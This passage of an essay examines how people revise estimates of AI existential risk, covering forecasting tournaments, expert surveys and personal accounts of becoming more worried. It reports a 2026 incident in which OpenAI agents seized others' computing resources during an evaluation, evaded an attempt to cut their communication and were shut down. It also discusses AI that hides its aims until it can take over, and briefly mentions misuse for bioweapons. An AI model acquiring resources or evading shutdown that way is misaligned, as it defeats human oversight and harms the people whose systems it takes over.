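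Carlsmith thought he had made this mistake himself. In his 2021 report, he estimated the overall risk at 5% and the chance that people would build the dangerous kind of system at 65%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a risk of about 8% if such systems exist, which implies he would then be about 92% confident that humanity would survive them with its prospects intact. Soon after publishing, he realised he would expect to be much more frightened than that by machines that outperformed people at science, strategy and persuasion. He raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, which implies a risk above 15% once the systems exist, if the 65% stays the same.

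Carlsmith blames the low figure partly on his gut, which he had once treated as a useful check on his reasoning. Gut feelings often don't reflect what people know until they encounter it directly. Recruits may know that trenches are horrible and still set off for war in high spirits, and people who have always known they will die are shaken when a doctor shows them the scans. In April 2023, Carlsmith read about an experiment in which 25 AI agents lived in a simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party. It made him feel more likely to be living in a simulation himself, though he had long expected such experiments.

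The averaging rule also limits how likely anyone should think a large change in their estimate is. Because a probability can't fall below zero, nobody should see more than a 50% chance that their estimate will ever double, or more than a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. Thorstad once put the risk at one in five million, so he should have seen at most a 1-in-10,000 chance that evidence would ever raise his estimate to 0.2%. Carlsmith acknowledges that Thorstad doubts whether such estimates make sense. The same limit applies to pessimists. Someone 99.99% sure of doom should see less than a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

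By this standard, Carlsmith's doubling of his estimate should have looked improbable to him in 2021. He says he may since have seen enough worrying evidence to justify it, but that he may simply have been wrong. In such cases, he advises saying "oops" and adopting the better number rather than moving slowly for the sake of consistency.

### Whether to trust your future fear

Someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. Carlsmith raises this problem and replies that he generally trusts his future self, who will have much more information, and that he would also defer to a future self who turned out to be less afraid. That is reasonable if the future self has learned something. But if GPT-6 is exactly as capable as you predicted, your extra fear could be correcting an estimate that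 was too low, or it could be irrational, like the fear of flying. The averaging rule shows that your present and future estimates conflict, but not which one to change.

Growing steadily more worried can be reasonable. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace in which you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign saying so a mile downstream. You will probably see no sign and raise your estimate to 10%. A person who thinks AGI is likely but probably safe could likewise become more worried as AGI gets closer, but that alone wouldn't justify jumping to 50%.

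Carlsmith thinks people should generally expect evidence to move them towards the truth, but one reader of the essay imagined somebody who sees a 1% chance of catastrophe every year until 2050 and none afterwards. That person's estimate of the total risk would fall from about 21% at the start of 2027 to 1% by the final year, even if the catastrophe then happened. Another reader objected to Carlsmith's relaxed attitude towards estimates that go up and down with a person's mood. If someone follows Bayes' rule, their estimate should have less than a 0.5% chance of going from 20% to 30% and back ten times in a row. Carlsmith agreed. People whose estimates change with their mood would probably do better to report something in between.

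A few philosophers reject the rule. Kevin Dorst, a professor at MIT, argues that it can be rational to predict which way your beliefs will move, and uses this to explain political polarisation. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the rule against him. Even if Dorst is right about politics, his view does little to excuse someone who can already describe the evidence they expect and how they will react to it.

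### Other people's opinions

Suppose five colleagues tell you they are worried about AI, and each would be three times as likely to worry if the danger were real than if it weren't. If they reached their views independently, the likelihood ratios multiply to 243, and a 5% estimate should rise to 93%. If all five are repeating the same report, they count as roughly one opinion, and the estimate should rise to about 14%.

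Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that many people were making this mistake, treating one another's timelines as independent when everything they knew might come from the same ten or so people. In reply, Evan Gaensbauer recalled more than a dozen people telling him in 2018 that AI was about to reach a certain milestone. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. He traced the opinion back one step further, to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, so his opinion was useful evidence, but the people repeating it should have counted as a single source.

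Asking for reasons doesn't fully solve the problem, because a listener may accept a technical argument mainly out of respect for the person making it. One commenter on Forethought's *Broad Timelines* tries to prevent "deference cascades" by stating probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring to anyone. Rosenberg and colleagues found that, for both worried and sceptical forecasters, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds. They think this is probably because a change of mind by people you trust suggests that surprising new information has appeared. It would be weaker evidence of new information if the peers were all watching one another.

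How to combine experts' opinions depends on whether they are based on the same evidence. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, separates how far the evidence supports a catastrophe, how far it counts against one, and how much an expert doesn't know. In his example, two experts are 4.5% and 6% certain of a catastrophe, and each assigns 70% to not knowing. If they studied different evidence, their combined certainty is 7.8%, more than either had alone. If they read the same articles, it is 5.2%, between the two. Lohn would like experts to report all three quantities, because an expert who gives only a probability of 25% could know a lot or almost nothing. He accepts that the extra numbers would also be guesses.

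Even independent opinions can mislead if they come only from people who are already convinced, as with the survey of AI safety leaders. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* reports that 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of philosophers in a broad survey. If 1,000 students read the case for AI risk and it convinces 20, who all take jobs in AI safety, a visitor to the field will meet 20 worried experts and none of the other 980. The visitor would meet the same 20 if the argument were wrong but persuaded one student in fifty, so their worry is very weak evidence. Their arguments and experiments may still be excellent, and the visitor can assess those directly.

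If worried researchers are more likely to reply to a survey, collecting more replies in the same way doesn't remove the bias. It only gives a more precise estimate of the views of those who tend to reply. AI Impacts, defending its own survey of researchers, points to another that had 53% more replies but a much lower response rate (4%).

### When the calculation changes and the world doesn't

The AI Futures Project's new model put full coding automation three to five years later than its old model did, which gave anyone who had relied on the old model a reason to move their own date. Somebody who based a quarter of their forecast on it might move about a quarter as far, or roughly a year. But it would be a mistake to conclude that AI progress had slowed and push the date back again.

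The same applies to Carlsmith's revision. He doubled his 5% estimate within a couple of years, but by his own account much of the change came from noticing what his old numbers implied rather than from discovering a new danger. Readers who never accepted the 5% therefore have little reason to change their own estimates, though those who adopted it should check whether they share his mistake.

### When a new probability should change nothing

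Sometimes a higher estimate shouldn't change what someone does, though one reader of Carlsmith's essay complained that people felt smug about having become worried early but hadn't worked out what to do differently. If Ines and Tomas both learn of the sabotage, Ines's estimate rises from 1% to about 3% and Tomas's from 20% to 43%, which is still below his threshold of 50%, so neither should change jobs. But Tomas is now close enough to the threshold that he should switch if he comes to think that doubling the field would remove 0.12% of the risk instead of 0.1%.

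The size of a revision is therefore a poor guide to its importance. If the worried person in Rosenberg and colleagues' example would work on AI at any risk above 5%, their crux can't affect that choice, even though it might cut their estimate by 19 points. The sceptic's numbers fit Ines, who puts the risk at 1% and would leave AI if her estimate fell below 0.5%. If the sceptic's crux doesn't happen, her estimate falls by only 0.6 points, to 0.41%, and she should change careers. She has no reason to leave yet, because her estimate is still 1%. But since there is an 80% chance that she will want to leave later, she should prefer a job that teaches her skills she could use elsewhere.

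Governments also have thresholds for acting on a risk. One sceptic in the study thought the policy response to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should be the same as to a 25% chance, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". This is right about cheap measures such as independent testing, which would be worth having at either figure. It is less convincing about a long halt to AI development, which might do more harm than good at 1% but be well worth it at 25%.

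## What happens when people who disagree debate the risk

Experts and superforecasters disagreed about AI throughout the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. To find out whether more time and better discussion would bring them together, the institute paid 22 people to argue about AI for two months in 2023. One of them was the sceptic who called a 1% risk and a 25% risk both "too damn high". Neither side changed its view much. The concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

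The institute's study, published in March 2024, used adversarial collaboration, a method in which people who disagree work together to describe their dispute fairly and agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds.

### Eight weeks of argument

The organisers recruited 11 sceptics who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The organisers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

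The sceptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this may be the most important century. Both groups then posted forecasts and reasons on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view. Most of the sceptics also questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on these activities, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

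The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless wouldn't normally count. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found this focus confusing, and thought extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

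Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Only one of the six mentioned something that sounds like a point from the discussions, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. The arguments therefore seem to have changed participants' estimates even less than the medians suggest.

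The choice of participants made a large shift unlikely. The sceptics still put the risk below 1% after months of discussion in the tournament, so anyone those discussions had persuaded wasn't eligible. Many of the concerned participants worked on AI safety for a living. The study is good evidence about people with settled opinions but weak evidence about everyone else.

### Whether they had misunderstood each other

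Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the two sides had never properly heard each other's arguments, as some readers of the 2022 results suspected.

At the end, participants listed the best arguments for both positions. The sceptics wrote that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The concerned participants gave nearly the same list when they described the sceptics' position. The sceptics likewise reproduced the concerned participants' worries about instrumental convergence, fast progress and careless companies.

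Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement, which seems about right. Some participants still complained that the other side had misread them, and people can recite an argument accurately without having taken it seriously. But participants who could state the opposing case this well were at least not arguing against a distorted version of it.

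### What each side was waiting to see

Another explanation was that the two groups expected different things to happen soon. If so, they should agree more once they knew how the next few years had gone. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. They made quick forecasts on the best 33 and spent about an hour each on a few others.

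The table gives each group's median answers for some of them. The figures after the arrow are the group's estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance → estimate if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance → estimate if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% → 25% / 23% | 1% → 1% / 0.1% |
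| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% → 6% / 32% | 3% → 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% → 28% / 17% | 5% → 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% → 40% / 19% | 2% → 0.2% / 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% → 25% / 25% | 10% → 0.1% / 0.1% |

The evaluator question was the best shared crux, but the organisers expected it to close only about 5% of the gap. They illustrate this with two participants, given the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, who was concerned, put it at 22.9%. If an evaluator found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap would widen. If no evaluator did, Yael would drop to 19.4%. Since both thought a finding unlikely, they could expect the gap to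 shrink by about one percentage point. The question would narrow the disagreement mainly by reassuring the concerned if years passed without a finding, since a finding would hardly alarm the sceptics.

Each group would be moved most by its own peers. If three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, the concerned participants' median estimate would fall to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change theirs at all. One of these sceptics, under the alias Gus, said the researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so he might not have reason to change his mind if they changed theirs. The concerned participants were less distrustful, and many would take some notice of superforecasters.

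Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person in each group would not change their estimate of the risk in response to faster economic growth, a partisan split over AI or compulsory testing before release. Participants disagreed about the effect of explosive growth, meaning a year before 2070 in which the world economy grew by more than 15%. Ten said it would raise their estimate of the risk, and eight said it would lower it, since such fast growth might show that people had learned to control powerful AI.

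So different expectations about the 2020s explain little of the disagreement, perhaps partly because 2030 is so far from 2100. Better questions might exist, and the organisers never asked how people would react if several surprising things happened together.

### By 2100 or by 3023

The groups came much closer to agreeing when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of disasters caused by AI. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 out of 10.

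| When AI causes a severe outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median.)

Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median forecast was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that companies and governments might decide not to deploy powerful systems widely.

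Much of the convergence between the 40% and the 30% comes from widening the definition of disaster, and the rest comes from extending the period to a thousand years. The concerned group's final estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics', but its estimate for severe outcomes by the same date was less than five times as high. The longer period also hides a disagreement about when the danger will come, which matters a great deal for priorities. Someone who expects most of the danger after 2200 has good reason to leave most of the work to later generations, unlike someone who expects it before 2100.

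Still, the sceptics put the chance of a severe global disaster this century at 7.6%, and many of them regarded their own estimates as worryingly high. Gus remarked that for his side "a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Demonstrations and chains of reasoning

The last explanation was that the groups disagreed about more than AI. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so sudden human extinction seemed very unlikely. The concerned group noted that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent newcomer to be bad for those already there.

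They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. The concerned participants were willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments help forecast the future, and wanted to see AI systems do dangerous things.

The sceptics were right that each step in a long argument is a chance to go wrong, and that most predictions of unprecedented change have failed. But their own case had many steps too. They argued that extinction requires a long series of failures, and Yael replied that survival may require a long series of successes. Counting steps can't settle which description is right, because that depends on what happens by default once very capable systems exist. Waiting for a demonstration works best for dangers that give a warning first, so it is a reasonable policy towards an AI system that hacks a company but a poor one towards a system that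 behaves well until it can take over.

I would therefore expect demonstrations to persuade sceptics only gradually, and the study supports this.

 

One proposed crux was whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence. The answer would not change either group's median estimate, partly because participants thought such examples would be easy to produce.

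### Whether the evidence has arrived

The evaluator crux has a demanding definition. By the end of 2030, METR or a similar organisation must conclude that leading models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources effectively, and evade deactivation "in the wild". One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought one of the detailed criteria was much harder to meet than the others, because frontier models need specialised hardware that a team of human engineers would have to set up.

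The attack on Hugging Face comes close to meeting the crux in some respects, because OpenAI's agents acquired other people's computing resources and got round one attempt to stop them communicating. But Hugging Face cut them off, OpenAI deactivated the main model, and METR did not conclude that the agents could survive a determined attempt to shut them down. So the crux seems not to have been met, though it still could be in the next four years.

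A related crux was whether a developer would disable an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it showed power-seeking behaviour, which could include hacking on its own initiative. The median sceptic gave this a 5% chance by 2030 and the median concerned participant 30%. It has probably now happened, as OpenAI's deactivation of the model seems to fit. By their own forecasts, the sceptics should now put the risk at about 0.2% and the concerned participants at about 30%, which would leave them further apart than before.

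Those forecasts are more than three years old, and the Forecasting Research Institute doesn't appear to have published new estimates from the same 22 people. A sceptic who imagined a minor incident in 2023 might react more strongly to 700 agents attacking a real company. Asking the participants again would be cheap, and it would test whether people who say they need a demonstration change their minds when they get one.

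### Offering money for persuasion

In the earlier, larger 2022 tournament, participants discussed the risks for four months and could earn money by persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute found that few changed their minds, even among the most active.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely about the distant future because nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, the researchers report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

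The second finding is evidence of bias in the worried group, since it suggests they had misjudged the people around them. The first is weaker evidence, because someone who believes the danger comes from systems nobody has built yet would also make ordinary forecasts for next year and alarming ones for 2100.

People are this stubborn in debates about other subjects too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what scholars said after collaborating with their opponents. About 34% described some change in belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Several in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, which is useful even if neither side gives up.

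### Tools and agents

Field surveyed experts to find the beliefs behind their disagreement. Of the 1,090 people who received an invitation, 111 took part, mostly academic researchers in machine learning. They rated their agreement with nine statements drawn from earlier interviews. The researcher Vael Gates had interviewed around 100 AI experts in 2022 about the standard arguments for existential risk, and Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of the transcripts.

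The answers formed two clusters. People with a "tool" view tended to believe that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People with an "agent" view tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks.

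The clusters are only tendencies, and some respondents fit neither. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are consistent with each other.

Field also asked how well people knew certain AI safety terms. Some 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than the people checking them, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

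People who knew about instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Some of this correlation probably comes from the AI safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample and learn these terms as part of their job. Most of them came from a single fellowship programme in the field. Repeating the analysis without them would show whether familiarity still goes with concern among people who don't work on the problem.

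### Whether learning the arguments makes people worry

Field tested this directly by giving each respondent one of four short passages. Three warned about dangerous technology: the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment, the technologist Bill Joy on technological risks in general, and Leopold Aschenbrenner on a dramatic near future. The fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

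The passages' lack of effect is weak evidence against the idea that people are sceptical mainly because they don't know the arguments. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage if they were evenly divided, and each passage took less than five minutes. A test that small would miss anything but a large shift. The choice of texts may also have limited the effect. Gates found that machine learning researchers prefer technical material by other machine learning researchers to philosophical arguments, and respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing.

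A longer session had a clearer effect on a different audience. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk, answered a moderator's counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares 89 people's answers before and after the event. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates of the risk and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

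This is evidence that hearing the case can cause concern, at least that evening. But Soares co-wrote the paper, the audience had chosen to come, and nobody checked whether the newcomers still felt the same a month later. The event also didn't reproduce Field's pattern. Before the talk, people who knew more about the subject were not noticeably more worried than those who knew less.

An audience that hears both sides may become less convinced of the risk. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. About two-thirds of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark before the debate, and that share fell by a few percentage points afterwards.

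Familiarity with the arguments and concern about the risk probably each increase the other. Newcomers can become worried when they hear the arguments, and worried people read more and sometimes work in the field. To find out how much each effect contributes, researchers could randomly assign AI experts either to spend ten hours on the best material from both sides or to carry on as usual, then question everyone six months later. Participants in the adversarial collaboration spent enough time on both sides' arguments, but there was no comparison group, and they had mostly made up their minds before it began.

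## Reasons people give for becoming more concerned

The forecasters in the adversarial collaboration barely changed their views after two months of paid argument. But outside experiments, some well-known people have become much more worried about AI and have explained why. Others who made headlines in 2026 had already been worried for years, and had changed jobs or become more willing to speak publicly.

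### Surprise at what AI could do

Soon after ChatGPT came out, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the research behind modern neural networks, both concluded that human-level AI could arrive earlier than they had thought. Hinton told The New York Times in May 2023 that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. In July, Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI, which he had once expected to take decades or even centuries, might be only a few years away.

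Hinton became more concerned after studying, in his last years at Google, whether computers could save energy by working more like brains. He came to suspect that digital systems had the better way of learning. Thousands of identical copies of a neural network can each study different data, then pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their connections. It is as if 10,000 people each took a different course and all of them then knew what every course taught. No two brains have the same connections, so people have to teach one another by talking, and Hinton reckons that a sentence carries only about 100 bits of information. He was also struck that GPT-4 knew far more than any one person, even though it had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain.

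This is a good reason to expect AI to overtake people sooner. But learning efficiently doesn't give a system bad goals, so this argument supports Carlsmith's claim about capability much more than his claim about alignment. Hinton also already knew that copies could share what they learned, because engineers had trained networks this way for years. The new evidence was how well the resulting models worked. One of Google's models could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long treated as a test of understanding.

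Both men had discussed the subject before. In 2015 Hinton told The New Yorker that he expected nothing of the kind before 2070, but also that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. In a 2016 interview with MIT Technology Review, Bengio played down the idea that researchers were close to building dangerously intelligent machines. By the end of 2024 Hinton put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%. Without a comparable figure from before 2023, it is hard to tell how far his estimate rose. Bengio found the change uncomfortable, telling the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work.

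### The July incident

Hinton and Bengio were reacting to AI's capabilities, whereas *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a reaction to AI's behaviour. The author already worked for an organisation focused on AI safety and put P(doom) at 5% to 15%, but "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way". They had read Yudkowsky's warnings in 2022 and found them intellectually convincing, but did little about them. Later they helped make a video about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and found the book increasingly silly, especially the idea that an AI system would break out during a laboratory evaluation.

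Then OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. The author now thinks we are heading for a serious loss of control unless society responds. They also think there is less time to respond than they previously expected, and they trust AI companies even less.

They give no new probability, and the change may be smaller than it sounds. They think society will more likely than not leave this path, and that the city below their plane window will probably still be there in fifty years. If they meant, say, a 60% chance of leaving the path, the remaining 40% would be several times their old estimate of 5% to 15%. But the 40% would be for a serious loss of control, and the old estimate may have been for a different outcome.

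Anyone who thought such a breakout was ridiculous should have changed their mind when one happened. Some of the author's claims go beyond the evidence, such as the suggestion that groups of agents could soon establish themselves on the internet and be very hard to remove. METR found no agents trying to gain control over people.

The author had believed that nothing like this would happen because nothing like it ever had. The author says this belief acted as "a kind of protective emotional buffer", and that the incident removed it. Carlsmith described the same gap in 2023, between knowing about a danger and feeling that it is real. If the author's old estimate was low because the danger didn't feel real, part of the change corrects a mistake the author was already making before July.

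### Arguments people had avoided

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes a change in his thinking that began when Jacob Tsimerman, a fellow Fields Medallist, asked him to join the scientific advisory panel of a new AI safety institute. Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and wanted more people to think about the question. He decided to study it properly only after agreeing to join.

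Until recently Gowers had worried about climate change rather than AI. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, in which his main argument was that an AI system would need to want things before it could want to kill everyone. The recording never came out, and Gowers suspects this was mostly because his arguments were too elementary to interest Yudkowsky. He now thinks of the debate as having layers, with the objections that occur to people straight away at the bottom, then the standard replies, then replies to those, and so on. Nearly all of his own objections had come from the bottom layer.

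He also admits that he had resisted thinking about the subject. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it. He had similarly avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian. When another mathematician gave him a copy of Yudkowsky and Soares's book this autumn, he finished it within 24 hours and thought it better than he had expected.

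Gowers has moved from mild scepticism to serious uncertainty, and he says he is far too unsure to argue for any particular view. His account is a reason to discount the opinions of people who dismiss the risk without having looked into it, since some of them may be avoiding the same moral demands, but it doesn't show that the people who have looked into it are right. Standard replies to objections can be wrong too, and critics such as Thorstad, Belrose and Pope make objections that take several rounds of replies into account. Someone who has just learned that their first objection has an answer may not yet know the best objections to that answer.

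Holden Karnofsky became more concerned over several years. In 2012, when he was running GiveWell, he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that it hadn't made a good case for donations and had overlooked "tool" AI, which, like Google Maps, would give people information and let them make the decisions. In 2016 he listed the risks of advanced AI among three important issues he had changed his mind about. By then Open Philanthropy, which he led, had made those risks a priority, and in 2017 it announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI.

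Karnofsky said his views changed gradually over years of investigation and conversation, not because of any single event. This seems a healthy way to change one's mind, but an outsider can't easily tell how much he was swayed by the arguments and how much by the people around him. Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that he was engaged to Dario Amodei's sister and shared a house with Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI. His old argument about tools has proved partly right, since chatbots are quite like what he had imagined, but companies went on to build agents as well.

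### A danger that came to look easier

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, argued in 2023 that large language models wouldn't destroy the human race. He reasoned that they could only talk, so they would have to persuade people to destroy themselves or teach someone how to do it. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (Smith, 2026), he responds to readers who wanted to know why his tone had become much gloomier.

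Readers thought one writer had changed his beliefs about AI when he published a sad post about it replacing humans as the most powerful beings on Earth. He had always expected something to replace humans eventually, and usually wrote about it more cheerfully. His simple explanation, a few days later, was "I was in a worse mood", because his pet rabbit was sick.

However, he says he has changed his mind about catastrophes that would kill people. He hadn't foreseen that language models would write and run software with little human help, even though code is a language and computers can check it. This made him think of new dangers. For example, if AI wrote the software for tractors and food processing, a hostile system could stop the machines and starve people who no longer knew how to fix them. He doesn't rank this among his top concerns, because rival AI systems could probably help repair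 the damage.

Smith's greatest fear is a terrorist who removes the safeguards from a powerful model and has it write two programs. One would design 100 viruses, each ten times as contagious as COVID-19 and fatal to 90% of the people it infected. The other would hack into automated laboratories to make and release them. Bioweapons were already on his 2023 list of ways humanity could die, but he came to think an attacker would need less skill and fewer accomplices.

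Smith's change of mind is clearer than most because he names the assumption that failed. But he says he isn't an expert in biology. A program that designs viruses is also much harder to get right than ordinary software, because a simulation can't replace laboratory testing. Smith cites a study in which virologists scored 22% on difficult questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. The study supports the idea that AI could advise an attacker, but it didn't test whether AI could design a new virus and have it made. Smith gives no probability, and still considers extermination by robots highly unlikely in the near future.

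### A change of career

Tsimerman's concern had been growing for a decade before his seemingly sudden announcement in July 2026 that he would work on AI safety, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* (2026). He had written the 2025 taxonomy of extinction scenarios with Andrew Critch a year before he won the Fields Medal. Days after the win, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (2026) reported that he was leaving the University of Toronto for OpenAI. In September he announced that he had co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Gowers advises and which has no ties to any company.

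More recently, staying in mathematics has come to look less valuable to Tsimerman. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he predicts that AI will be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He has stopped taking graduate students because he fears they would be training for a career that may not exist. Someone who expects two more years of important theorems, rather than thirty, gives up much less by leaving mathematics. Tsimerman could therefore have had good reason to move even if his estimate of the danger had stayed the same.

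The size of the risk seems to have drawn him more than the work itself. *World’s Best Mathematicians Discuss AI with Me* (2026), a science journalist's newsletter, reports that he feels compelled by it but hasn't yet found the same joy in AI research as in mathematics. Gowers gives the calculation behind this attitude: if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. That figure is right if the probability falls by 0.1 percentage points. If they instead removed 0.1% of a 10% risk, they would save about 800,000 lives in expectation, which is still a lot for a small institute.

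### Warnings from laboratory staff

Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and said he was leaving the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his complaint that the companies' safety work couldn't withstand the pressure to compete, though he didn't call it fake. Researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making such decisions alone.

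Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" solve the problem. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees, whom it does not name, replied to Coxon's post in agreement.

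Hubinger was publicly restating a long-held view in starker terms. In his 2025 essay, he had already called alignment a hard, unsolved problem and said he was very worried about future models. Coxon's case is less clear, because neither report describes what he believed when he joined OpenAI. He may have come to think AI more dangerous, lost faith in his employers, or decided that he could no longer justify work he had always thought risky. Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, although they apparently agree about the danger.

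Most people had not known that AI researchers held such views. Millions discovered that week that leading researchers routinely debate the odds of human extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger's figure was informative for people who had assumed that AI companies thought their products were safe, but people who already knew that AI safety leaders gave a median of 25% learned almost nothing from it and had no reason to become more worried.

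### How far to trust the accounts

Nearly all these explanations are self-reports made after the change. People can be wrong about why they changed their minds, and a vivid event is easier to remember than years of half-noticed conversations. They may also exaggerate how sceptical they used to be, since a converted sceptic makes a better story than somebody who was always fairly worried. Comparing these accounts with what people said before the change is a useful check.

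| Person | Evidence of the earlier view | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 2015 interview | Change of mind, mainly about timing |
| Bengio | 2016 interview | Change of mind, mainly about timing |
| Karnofsky | 2012 critique | Change of mind, then of priority |
| Smith | 2023 post | Change of mind about misuse |
| Gowers | His memory and an unreleased recording | From mild scepticism to uncertainty |
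| Forum author | Their memory | Existing concern became much stronger |
| Tsimerman | 2025 paper, already worried | Change of career |
| Hubinger | 2025 essay, already worried | Long-held view made public |
| Coxon | None in the news reports | Unclear |

The bigger problem is that people who study the arguments and end up where they began rarely publish an essay about it, and few people would read one if they did. The cases therefore show that people become more concerned in several ways, but not how common each way is or whether more people become worried than stop worrying. The cases are also not independent, since Tsimerman recruited Gowers, and Gowers and the forum author were both reacting partly to the same book and incident.

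### What the sceptics had asked for

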